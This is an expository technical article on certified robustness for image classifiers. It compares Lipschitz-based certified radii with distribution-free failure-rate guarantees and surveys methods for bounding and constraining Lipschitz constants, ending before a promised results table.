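# Lipschitz guarantees and distribution-free guarantees for neural networks in high dimension

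## What the two kinds of guarantee say

A guarantee about a neural network is a proven statement about how the network behaves on inputs nobody has tried. The demand for such proofs grew out of a weakness in image classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) traces the discovery of this weakness to work from 2013 and 2014, which showed that a change too small for a person to notice can alter the class a network predicts. The altered inputs, called adversarial examples, take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a network can do well on ordinary photographs even though many of them are very close to images it gets wrong.

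Consider a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. A Lipschitz guarantee rules out failure within a given distance of a particular image. It uses a bound on how fast the network's output can change as the input changes, and it is a worst-case guarantee, meaning that it holds for every input in a stated set. A distribution-free guarantee limits the share of images on which the network fails. It is based on a random sample of the network's behaviour and applies to the average over images from the same source as the sample.

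Neither guarantee implies the other. A proof may cover every image near one photograph of a cat even though the network misclassifies a third of all other photographs. A network that fails on only one photograph in a million may still fail on an image almost identical to the one of the cat.

### Distances between images

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for research on certified networks, consists of images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the input dimension, d, is 3,072. Each number runs from 0 to 1, and the usual file formats store it in steps of 1/255.

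Whether two images are near each other depends on the distance used. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the 3,072 squared differences. The maximum-coordinate distance is the largest absolute difference. A ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of a point. It is round for the Euclidean distance and a cube for the maximum-coordinate distance.

If every coordinate changes by at most s, the Euclidean distance is at most √(ds²) = s√d, with equality when every coordinate changes by the full s. The largest cube that fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius r with the same center therefore allows each coordinate to change by up to r/√d. With d = 3,072, √d is about 55.4, so a Euclidean radius of 36/255, a common choice in published results, guarantees only about 0.65/255 per coordinate.

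This is less than one storage step (1/255). Two different stored images differ by at least one step in some coordinate, so the guarantee, read as a bound on maximum-coordinate distance, covers no stored image other than the original. Read as a bound on Euclidean distance, it does cover others, including those that differ by 36 steps in a single coordinate or by one step in each of 1,296 coordinates.

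The reverse conversion gives the Euclidean radius needed to guarantee robustness to a given change per coordinate. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) calculates that, on CIFAR-10, a guarantee of 2/255 per coordinate requires a Euclidean radius of 0.4347, and 8/255 requires 1.739. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) applies the same factor of 1/√d to its own CIFAR-10 certificates. The result is a lower bound. The network may well withstand larger changes per coordinate, because the ball meets the cube only at the corners and the proof doesn't cover the parts of a larger cube that lie outside the ball.

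### The Lipschitz constant and the margin

The network outputs ten scores, one for each class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The margin is the gap between that score and the next highest.

The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number such that moving the input by a distance r moves the scores by at most L times r. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, writes it as a supremum:

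L = sup over x ≠ x′ of ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where F is the function from images to scores and both distances are Euclidean. With another distance the same network has another constant. The constant belongs to the scores and not to the class labels, as Brau and colleagues point out: the label jumps when the input crosses from one class to the next, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

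The exact Lipschitz constant L of a trained network is usually too hard to compute, so proofs use a Lipschitz bound, which is any proven upper bound on L. The guarantee is weaker but still valid if the bound is larger than L, and it can be false if the number used is smaller than L.

Together these two quantities give a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably does not change. The prediction can change only after the margin has shrunk to zero, and L limits how fast the margin shrinks as the input moves. The radius is therefore the margin divided by the Lipschitz bound, times a constant. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that this constant depends only on how distance is measured.

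Neither the margin nor L means much alone. Multiplying all ten scores by 100 also multiplies the margin and L by 100, but leaves every prediction unchanged. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) use this point to argue against inferring anything about a classifier's decisions from L alone. An example from Brau and colleagues shows that the margin alone can also mislead. On one CIFAR-10 image, a standard network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but the whole margin vanishes within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, an average loss of some 146 units of margin per unit of distance. A network built to have L at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which is still small because it allows a change of only about 1.1/255 in every coordinate.

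A certified radius proves that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If the network classifies an image of a cat as a dog, the certificate shows only that it classifies every image in the ball around that image as a dog. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a stated value. This figure mixes the two kinds of claim, because each certificate covers every point in one ball, but the share is an average over a test sample and has sampling error.

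Robustness and certifiability are also separate properties. Brau and colleagues give the example of a network that heavy data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) has made hard to fool, though no one has a way to prove it. A linear classifier can be certified but may not be robust, because an exact formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

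### The failure rate and the confidence level

The second kind of guarantee assumes that the network's input images are drawn at random from some distribution. The failure rate p is the probability that the network fails on an image drawn from that distribution. A failure can be any event that can be checked for each image separately; here it means that the network predicts the wrong class.

Nobody can observe p directly, but a sample carries information about it through one elementary fact. A single draw misses an event of probability p with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent the probabilities multiply, and N draws all miss the event with probability

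(1 − p)^N.

A network that fails on one image in a thousand (p = 0.001) has about a 37% chance of having no failures on N = 1,000 test images, and about a 5% chance on N = 3,000. A network that fails on one image in a million has about a 99% chance of having no failures on 10,000 test images.

The formula does not contain d, so it gives the same numbers for images of 3,072 values, images of three million values, or coin tosses. It also contains nothing about the network, which may be arbitrarily steep between the sampled points.

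Because the sample is random, any bound on p computed from it is random too, and an unlucky sample gives a false bound. The confidence level, usually written 1 − δ, is the probability over the draw of the sample that the bound is true. Von Berg and colleagues base their theory on a bound of this form, which limits the gap between error on the sample and error on the whole distribution with probability at least 1 − δ.

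The two probabilities in such a statement are easy to confuse. In "the failure rate is at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence", the 0.1% bounds the probability of failure on the next image, while the 95% means that the procedure produces a correct bound at least 95% of the time. Multiplying the two is a mistake, and so is reading the statement as a 95% chance that the next image is safe.

### What "distribution-free" assumes

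A distribution-free guarantee holds for any distribution of the inputs, provided the sample comes from that same distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain the term for conformal prediction, a method that uses a held-out sample to output sets of answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate. They don't assume that the distribution is smooth or that it belongs to a parametric family, such as the Gaussians. The guarantee holds even if the trained model fits the data badly, and it holds at every sample size, whereas many classical statistical results hold only in the limit of large samples.

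The second half is a real assumption, usually that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are the main case, but draws without replacement from a fixed pool of images are also exchangeable.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and the difference affects the miss probability. Suppose that half of all cameras have a defect that makes the network fail on every image, and that the other half have none. The network's failures on images from one randomly chosen camera are exchangeable, and each image has a failure probability of 1/2. The probability that all N images pass is also 1/2 for any N, whereas the formula (1 − p)^N gives (1/2)^N. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, but the formula needs independent draws, which here means choosing a camera at random again for each image.

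When the assumption holds, certified rules tend to break their limits less often than the guarantees allow. In a control experiment, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) split data at random into a calibration part, used to set the rule, and a test part. The guarantee allowed each certified rule a 10% chance of breaking its limit, and the rules did so in 4 of 6,600 runs. The same paper notes that the assumption fails when the calibration data come from some types of machine and the rule is then used on data from others.

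*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists three other ways to lose the distribution-free guarantee: someone picks the test items by hand to stress hard cases, the system changes between calibration and use, or an adversary chooses the inputs after seeing the calibration set. Adversarial examples fall under the third. An attacker's image is not drawn from the distribution of ordinary photographs, so a bound on the failure rate does not apply to it, however large the sample used to compute the bound. A certified radius does cover the image if it lies inside the ball.

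### Isoperimetry

Some results about Lipschitz functions in high dimension do need to know something about the distribution, and the usual assumption is isoperimetry. Roughly, a distribution has this property if every function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the probability. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give the exact form. A distribution has c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

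P(|f(X) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−d t² / (2cL²)),

where X is a random input and E f is the mean of f. The dimension stands in the exponent, so for fixed c and L the chance of a deviation of size t falls exponentially as d grows.

A Gaussian whose coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1/d, has the property with c = 1. Its draws have length close to 1, and two of them are typically about 1.4 apart, so a function with L = 1 can differ by about 1.4 between them. But at d = 3,072, the probability that the function differs from its mean by 0.1 or more is at most 2 exp(−15.36), about 4 in ten million. At d = 10, the same bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

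A distribution concentrated on two small clusters far apart lacks the property. For example, half the probability could lie very near a point a and half very near a point b, one unit away. The distance to a, cut off at some large value to keep it bounded, is a function f with Lipschitz constant 1. It is close to 0 on one cluster and close to 1 on the other, so it differs from its mean by about one half on every draw. For the inequality to hold, its right-hand side at t = 1/2 must be at least 1. This requires c to be at least about d/(8 ln 2), or 554 at d = 3,072, so c grows in proportion to the dimension and cancels it.

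Peter notes that if draws from a distribution with isoperimetry pass through a map with Lipschitz constant M, the output also has isoperimetry, with c multiplied by M². This helps in judging intermediate cases. For example, a map that turned the Gaussian above into the two clusters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 23. The log-Sobolev inequality is a related but stronger condition, and its constant worsens more with separation. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, *Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities for mixtures* (2018) obtains a bound on this constant that grows exponentially in the squared distance between their centres, and attributes the growth to the two separate peaks.

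Photographs of ten kinds of object may look more like clusters than like one Gaussian. Bubeck and Sellke allow for this by proving their theorem for mixtures in which each component has isoperimetry. The right value of d is also uncertain, because real images probably fill far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and about 40 for the much larger photographs of ImageNet. They call their own comparison with real data highly speculative. If d is 40 instead of 3,072, and c and L are still 1, the bound at t = 0.1 is again above 1.

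## Computing a certified radius from a Lipschitz bound

Suppose that the network assigns class y to an image x with margin M, and let L be any proven Lipschitz bound on its scores in Euclidean distance. Another class j can overtake y at a changed image x + δ only if the difference F_y − F_j, which is at least M at x, shrinks to zero. This difference is the scalar product of the ten scores with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the difference changes by at most √2 times the distance that the scores move, and the scores move by at most L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore stays the same whenever

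‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Brau and colleagues generalize it to p-norms by replacing √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This factor is 2 for the maximum-coordinate distance. The argument doesn't use the true class of x, so the radius certifies that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct.

With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.2/1.414, or about 36/255. In a network of ten layers, each of which can stretch distances by a factor of up to 3, multiplying the factors gives L = 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and a margin of 2 certifies a radius of only about 0.000024. This is far below one storage step (0.0039), so the ball contains no stored image except the original. Certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of nearly 11,800.

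Computing the margin takes one evaluation of the network, so nearly all the work is in finding L. The radius is inversely proportional to L, so a smaller valid L gives a larger radius for the same network.

### The product of the layer norms

The product of two functions' Lipschitz constants is a Lipschitz bound for their composition. The Lipschitz constant of a layer that computes Wx + b is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. Most activation functions have constant 1, including ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a chain of layers with such activations, the product of the spectral norms is therefore a Lipschitz bound. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, extend the rule to networks with branches. Their algorithm, AutoLip, goes through the operations in order and computes a bound for each one.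 It multiplies the bound of each input to the operation by the largest partial derivative with respect to that input, then adds the results.

The usual way to compute the spectral norm of a matrix W is the power method. It starts from a random vector, applies W and then its transpose, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. The matrix of a convolution is too large to handle directly, so Scaman and Virmaux use automatic differentiation to compute WᵀWx as the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² for the layer f, which takes little compute even for large networks.

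However, the power method approaches the norm from below, and Brau and colleagues warn that stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. If each of ten norms comes out 1% too low, the radius is about 11% too large. Gram iteration avoids this problem because it approaches the norm from above. Errors in certification software can be far more serious. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a method for training certified networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share.

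Even when computed correctly, the product can be far larger than the network's exact Lipschitz constant. The two are equal only if the direction each layer stretches most arrives at the next layer as the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose a network has ten layers that act on two numbers, with ReLUs between them. The odd layers multiply the first number by 3 and the second by 1/3, and the even layers do the reverse. Every layer has norm 3, so the product is 59,049. But each pair of layers cancels, so the network only replaces negative inputs with zero, and its exact constant is 1. If every layer multiplied both numbers by 3 instead, the product would still be 59,049, and so would the exact constant.

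The problem also occurs in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough that a grid search over the inputs could closely approximate the exact Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

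SeqLip refines the product bound. It treats neighbouring layers in pairs and finds the worst combination of activation slopes between 0 and 1 for each pair. In the most favourable theoretical case, this lowers the bound by a factor of π per activation layer, or nearly 100 for a network with five linear layers. The improvement was smaller in practice. For AlexNet, an early large image classifier, the bound fell from 36.2 million to 5.45 million. The second figure is not strictly proven, because a greedy search replaces the exact maximisation for large networks and the calculation keeps only the 200 largest singular values of each layer.

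### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), treats all layers jointly. Compare the network at two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δv_i be the resulting change in what enters neuron i, Δz_i the change in what leaves it, and ΔF the change in the scores. The slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so Δz_i lies between 0 and Δv_i, and

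Δz_i (Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0

for every neuron. Other activation functions satisfy a similar inequality with their own slope limits. The method looks for a number L and non-negative weights λ_i such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖ΔF‖² ≥ Σ 2λ_i Δz_i (Δv_i − Δz_i)

for all possible values of Δx and the Δz_i. In the actual network the right-hand side is never negative, so ‖ΔF‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖ and L is a Lipschitz bound.

The biases cancel when the network's equations for one input are subtracted from those for the other, so ΔF and the Δv_i are linear in Δx and the Δz_i. The condition therefore requires a quadratic expression in Δx and the Δz_i to be non-negative everywhere, which means its matrix must be positive semidefinite. The entries of that matrix are linear in L² and the λ_i, so finding the smallest L² is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that standard solvers can solve to its global optimum.

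The first two layers of the cancelling network show the gain. With L = 1 and weights of 1/9 and 9, the left-hand side minus the right-hand side equals

(Δx₁ − Δz₁/3)² + (Δx₂ − 3Δz₂)²,

which is never negative. LipSDP thus proves the exact constant, 1, where the product of the norms is 9.

The semidefinite step is slow for large networks. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of activations, so a network with twice as many neurons takes about eight times as long (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*). The code that Fazlyab and colleagues released offers one weight per neuron, one weight per layer, which is faster but gives a looser bound, and a variant that couples different neurons, which they describe as the most accurate. The coupled variant is unsuitable for a certificate because there are published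 counterexamples to it, which ul Abdeen and colleagues cite; they use one weight per neuron instead. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the computation without loosening the bound by splitting the large matrix condition into an equivalent collection of smaller ones. This helps most in deep networks.

ul Abdeen and colleagues go further in a training method called RS-LMI. They first replace the joint condition by a separate one for each layer, that τI − WᵀW be positive semidefinite. The smallest τ that satisfies it is the square of the layer's spectral norm, so this step leads back to the product of the norms and gives up the advantage of LipSDP. They then test each condition only on a random low-dimensional subspace (a "sketch") and add a penalty to the training loss for violations. On CIFAR-10 they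 report a network with L = 13.58 and 83% accuracy that needed 0.24 GB of memory, against 60 GB for LipDiff, an earlier semidefinite method, which reached 14.82. For a larger network, ResNet18 on ImageNet, they report L of about 65,464. A radius of 36/255 would then need a margin of about 13,000.

The claim that the sketched bound holds with high probability seems too strong in general. Suppose a layer stretches one direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions by a factor of 3 and sends every perpendicular direction to zero. A random subspace of 48 dimensions typically captures only √(48/3,072), or one eighth, of that direction's length, so the test would accept a norm of 3/8 when the true norm is 3. A certificate for such a network should use the full spectral norms of the finished layers.

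### Local bounds and exact computation

The Lipschitz bound L only has to hold inside the certified ball. One can therefore choose a trial radius R, find a Lipschitz bound L_R valid within distance R of the image, and certify the smaller of R and M/(√2 L_R). A smaller R tends to give a smaller L_R but also caps the certified radius, so the best R is the one that equals M/(√2 L_R).

A local bound can be tighter than a global one because some neurons cannot switch on or off within the ball. To find these neurons, ul Abdeen and colleagues describe propagating the input limits through the layers to get an interval for each neuron's input, which determines its possible slopes. A ReLU whose interval is entirely positive has slope 1 throughout the ball, and one whose interval is entirely negative has slope 0. LipSDP can use these narrower limits instead of the full range from 0 to 1. But 10,000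 test images require 10,000 such calculations, whereas a global L is computed once and applies to every image.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is feasible only for small networks. A ReLU network is linear on each region where the same neurons are switched on, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among these linear maps. With n neurons there may be as many as 2ⁿ on–off patterns. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the problem is NP-hard even for two layers, because a fast method for it would also maximise any convex quadratic function on a cube, which is known to be NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the constant for every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

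*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) presents LipMIP, a method that returns exact values on small examples, and finds that a reasonable upper bound can take far less computation. In the paper's comparison of networks of different widths trained on the same data, the exact constant rose only slightly with width, while the absolute error of the fast estimators kept growing.

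### Why sampled gradients certify nothing

For a network with several scores, steepness at a point is the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, and the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of this norm over all inputs. The largest norm measured over a sample of images can't exceed the Lipschitz constant and usually falls below it. Using this lower bound as L may therefore give a radius that is too large.

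In the ten-layer network of Scaman and Virmaux, the largest value at the data points was 10.04, while the grid search found 17.1. A radius computed from 10.04 would be at least 70% too large. The grid search can detect this error because the inputs have only two dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, a grid with just two values per coordinate would have more than 10⁹²⁴ points.

Lower bounds can still show when searching for a smaller global L is pointless. If the Jacobian has norm 100 at even one input, no valid global L is below 100, so by the formula above, a margin of 2 cannot certify a radius larger than 0.014.

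### Growth with dimension, width and depth

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, bound L before any attempt to control it, for ReLU networks with one output and random Gaussian weights, as at the start of training. With one hidden layer, the Euclidean constant is, with high probability, at least √d/(4√2) and at most a fixed multiple of √d, whatever the width. At d = 3,072 the lower bound is 9.8. For deeper networks that are wide enough, they prove a lower bound of √d/4, or 13.9 at the same d, but their upper bound contains a factor of 3√2, about 4.2, for every hidden layer.

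That exponential factor turns out to come from the proof. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, show under slightly stricter assumptions on the biases that a network with k hidden layers of width w has a constant of order at most

√d (√k + √ln(w/d)).

In these networks every square layer has a spectral norm close to 2√2, so ten such layers multiply the product of the norms by about 33,000. The true Lipschitz constant grows at most like the square root of the depth, apart from the logarithmic term.

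The growth with √d depends on the scale of the weights. Both papers choose a scale at which each layer preserves squared length on average. Geuchen and colleagues note that under He initialisation, the usual way to set starting weights, every bound gains a factor of 1/√d, which cancels the growth. The certified radius does not change, because the output shrinks by the same factor. At the papers' scale and with zero biases, the output for an image x is typically about ‖x‖ in size. Dividing this by a Lipschitz constant of order √d gives a radius of order ‖x‖/√d, the root-mean-square pixel value. The radius therefore stays about the same as d grows, while the length of the image grows like √d.

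Dirksen and colleagues find that the Lipschitz constant for the maximum-coordinate distance is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. The certified change per coordinate then falls like 1/√d, the same factor as in converting from balls to cubes.

Training increases a network's Lipschitz constant. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) tracked a lower and an upper bound on this constant in ordinary networks. The lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm on the training data, and the upper bound is the product of the layer norms. In a fully connected network of width 256 on a small one-dimensional dataset, training multiplied the lower bound by 63 and the upper bound by 66. At width 65,536, the factors were 40 and 10. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, both bounds rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit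 its training data, then fell.

Depth has the strongest effect on the gap between the bounds. For the MNIST networks of Scaman and Virmaux, the product rose from 174 at four layers to 4.5 million at ten, while the best lower bound rose only from 25.5 to 107.8. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude. The network's upper bound was on the order of 10²⁷ even before training. With that bound, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, far below the precision of a stored pixel value.

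Khromov and Singh argue that the true Lipschitz constant is near the lower bound, at least for inputs that resemble the data. When they mixed pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest Jacobian norms, the norms at the mixtures were higher by less than a factor of 2. Adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images raised the lower bound only slightly. In a toy problem with two inputs, the lower bound was 135.8, a dense sample of a million points gave 144.2, and the product was 389.1. This is good evidence that the product overstates the steepness of ordinary networks near real images, and by a very large factor in deep ones. It doesn't prove this for any particular ball, since all of these searches can miss a small steep region.

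Computing L exactly would still not give an ordinary network a large certified radius. The margin of the ResNet-56 described earlier falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 of one CIFAR-10 image, so no valid certified radius at that image can exceed that distance, which is about half of 36/255. Larger radii require a network trained or designed to be less steep.

### Attention

The product rule needs a finite Lipschitz constant for every layer, and the standard attention layer of transformers has none. An attention layer receives a sequence of vectors called tokens, which for an image usually represent small patches. It scores each token against all the others with a scalar product, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens after a linear map. The output therefore depends on the tokens through both the weights and the vectors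 being averaged.

An example with three tokens, each a single number, shows why the slope is unbounded. Let the tokens be a, t and −t, and set all the layer's parameters to 1. The output for the first token is the average of the three numbers, with weights proportional to exp(a²), exp(at) and exp(−at). At a = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in a moves weight from −t to t at a rate proportional to t, and each unit of weight moved changes the average by 2t. The slope at a = 0 is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no finite bound holds for all t.

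On a bounded set of inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the layer does have a finite constant. But it depends on how large the tokens can become inside the network, so a certificate also needs proven limits on their size. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, is a separate difficulty because its slope grows without limit as the variance within a token approaches zero. Khromov and Singh therefore report only lower bounds for the vision transformer they studied.

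Several substitutes restore a finite Lipschitz constant. One scores pairs of tokens by their negative squared distance instead of their scalar product. In the three-token example, the weights of the distant tokens then fall like exp(−t²), and the slope at a = 0 stays below 2.5 for every t. But the bound gets worse with longer sequences, since many distant tokens can together outweigh a near one. Another proposal rescales the attention scores during training. LipsFormer replaces all the troublesome parts, using a scaled cosine similarity in place of the scalar product, a normalisation that only subtracts the mean, and weighted shortcuts around the layers.

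These changes have improved training stability more than certification. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

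## Training a network to have a small Lipschitz constant

The usual way to get a larger certified radius is to build the network from 1-Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs. The product of the layer norms is then at most 1, so the whole network has a Lipschitz bound of L = 1.

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm produces such layers, but it doesn't by itself enlarge the certified radius. In the ten-layer network from the previous section, each layer multiplies one number by 3 and the other by 1/3, and the two numbers swap roles from one layer to the next. After the division, the factors are 1 and 1/9, so each pair of layers shrinks both numbers by a factor of 9. The bound on L falls from 59,049 to 1, but the margins also fall by a factor of 59,049, so the certified radius doesn't change.

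Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. All its singular values are then 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. ReLU can still shorten a vector by setting negative entries to zero, so designers often use activation functions that sort pairs of entries or take absolute values, which preserves length.

A network with L = 1 can still represent a wide range of functions. Brau and colleagues report proofs that sorting networks, and ReLU networks with shortcuts around their layers, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. They know of no such proof for functions with several outputs, which a classifier needs.

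### Keeping a layer orthogonal

A gradient step usually destroys orthogonality. For example, a layer that acts on two numbers might have weight matrix W = I and a training loss whose gradient G has rows (1, 2) and (4, 3). A step of size 0.1 changes the weights to I − 0.1G, whose singular values are about 1.12 and 0.49, so the layer now stretches one direction by 12% and shrinks another by about half. There are three established ways to deal with this loss of orthogonality.

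The oldest method, used in Parseval networks, adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of that matrix. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty alone replaces each singular value s by s(3 − s²)/2. In the example, 1.12 and 0.49 become 0.98 and 0.68, and after three more steps both are within 0.2% of 1. But the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality again at every update, and running the correction to convergence each time takes too much computation, so the trained layers are only nearly orthogonal. If 32 layers each have a norm of 1.01, the product of the norms is 1.37, so a certificate for such a network should use upper bounds on the actual norms instead of assuming they are 1.

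A parameterization makes the constraint exact. The optimizer adjusts a matrix θ of unconstrained numbers, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a formula whose result is always 1-Lipschitz. One choice is

Φ(θ) = exp(θ − θᵀ).

The matrix θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign, and the exponential of any skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal. For a layer on two numbers, θ − θᵀ has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), where a is the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ. Its exponential is a rotation by the angle a, so the layer remains a rotation however gradient descent changes a. But training must evaluate and differentiate Φ for every layer at every step. Convolutions require more computation, because many methods apply Φ separately at each spatial frequency, which takes a Fourier transform and its inverse in each layer, even after training.

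The third approach changes the optimizer so that W moves only within the set of orthogonal matrices. The update is

W ← W exp(−αA), with A = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2,

where α is the step size. In the example, A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so a step of 0.1 rotates W by 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. The formula drops the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink the layer. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet found an update of this kind that acts directly on the kernel of a convolution.

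### Why the loss must reward margin

With L = 1, a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is poorly suited to such small margins. It makes each class's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. If the nine wrong classes have equal scores, a margin of 0.2 gives the true class a probability of 12%, compared with 10% for a ten-way tie. The loss is therefore almost the same for a certified image as for a tie, and training reduces it about as much by enlarging an already sufficient margin as by correcting an error. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) found in *LiST* that a network constrained to L = 1 was much less accurate than one constrained to L = 32.

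The standard remedy is to divide the scores by a temperature t during training. With t = 1/32, a margin of 0.2 gives a probability of 98.5%, so the loss concentrates on images with smaller margins. It also has little reason to increase the margin further. Designers therefore subtract an offset m from the true class's score, which gives the loss

t · CE((F(x) − m e_y)/t, y),

where CE is the cross-entropy and e_y has a 1 in the position of the true class y and 0 elsewhere. With m = 0.2, an image with a margin of 0.2 counts as a tie, and training keeps pushing its margin up. A typical choice is m = √2 Lε for a target radius ε. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii and lowers ordinary accuracy.

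Other losses allocate the margin more selectively. GloRo adds an eleventh class whose score is the highest score among the classes not predicted, plus √2 Lε, so the predicted class outscores it only when the image has a certificate at radius ε. EMMA makes this offset depend on which other class is closest. The loss used for BRONet, discussed below, reduces the reward for images whose margin already exceeds the target.

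Chiron and colleagues choose L during training. After each pass through the data, their method finds the temperature T that best matches the network's predicted probabilities to its accuracy on held-out images. It then divides the allowed L by T, which tightens the constraint on an overconfident network and relaxes it on an underconfident one. Dividing the scores by T after training would correct the probabilities but leave every certified radius unchanged, since the margin and L would change by the same factor. The resulting compromise between accuracy and robustness is reproducible but not based on any particular safety requirement, so a user who needs a certain radius must still set the offset accordingly.

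### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) introduced a 1-Lipschitz network with up to 2 billion parameters. Most earlier certified networks had at most 32 million, and making them larger soon stopped improving their results.

LipNeXt stores a list of numbers, called channels, at each position of the image. A block first adds a learned number that depends on the position and multiplies each list by an orthogonal matrix R. It then shifts a different sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions, with wrap-around at the edges. Next it multiplies by Rᵀ and by a second orthogonal matrix M, and adds a bias. Finally it takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. The additions cancel when two inputs are compared, the matrices preserve distances, the shift only rearranges numbers, and the absolute value never increases a distance. The block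 is therefore 1-Lipschitz. The last step before classification computes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, and is also 1-Lipschitz.

The shifts replace convolutions and are the network's only way to combine information from different positions. Removing them lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6% at radius 36/255. Hu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem: a convolution on one channel with wrap-around preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. Their proof assumes a case of equality without establishing it, and the theorem fails on a 2 by 2 image for the kernel with one entry of −1/2 and three of 1/2. The theorem holds when the kernel is at most about half as wide as the image, which covers ordinary convolutions. The certificates don't depend on it.

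LipNeXt uses the third training method. Because each update is small, it approximates the matrix exponential by the first few terms of its series. For a 2×2 matrix and an update that rotates by 0.03 radians, stopping at the quadratic term stretches lengths by about one part in ten million. Over 100,000 such updates, the errors would add up to about 1%, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

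Training also runs in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant bits. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Rounding a score near 10 to this format can change it by 0.03, while a certificate at 36/255 may depend on a margin of only 0.2. Anyone relying on these certificates should bound the norms of the finished matrices in higher precision and subtract a rounding allowance from the margin.

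The table below gives the CIFAR-10 results as percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and the last three columns give certified robust accuracy at each radius.

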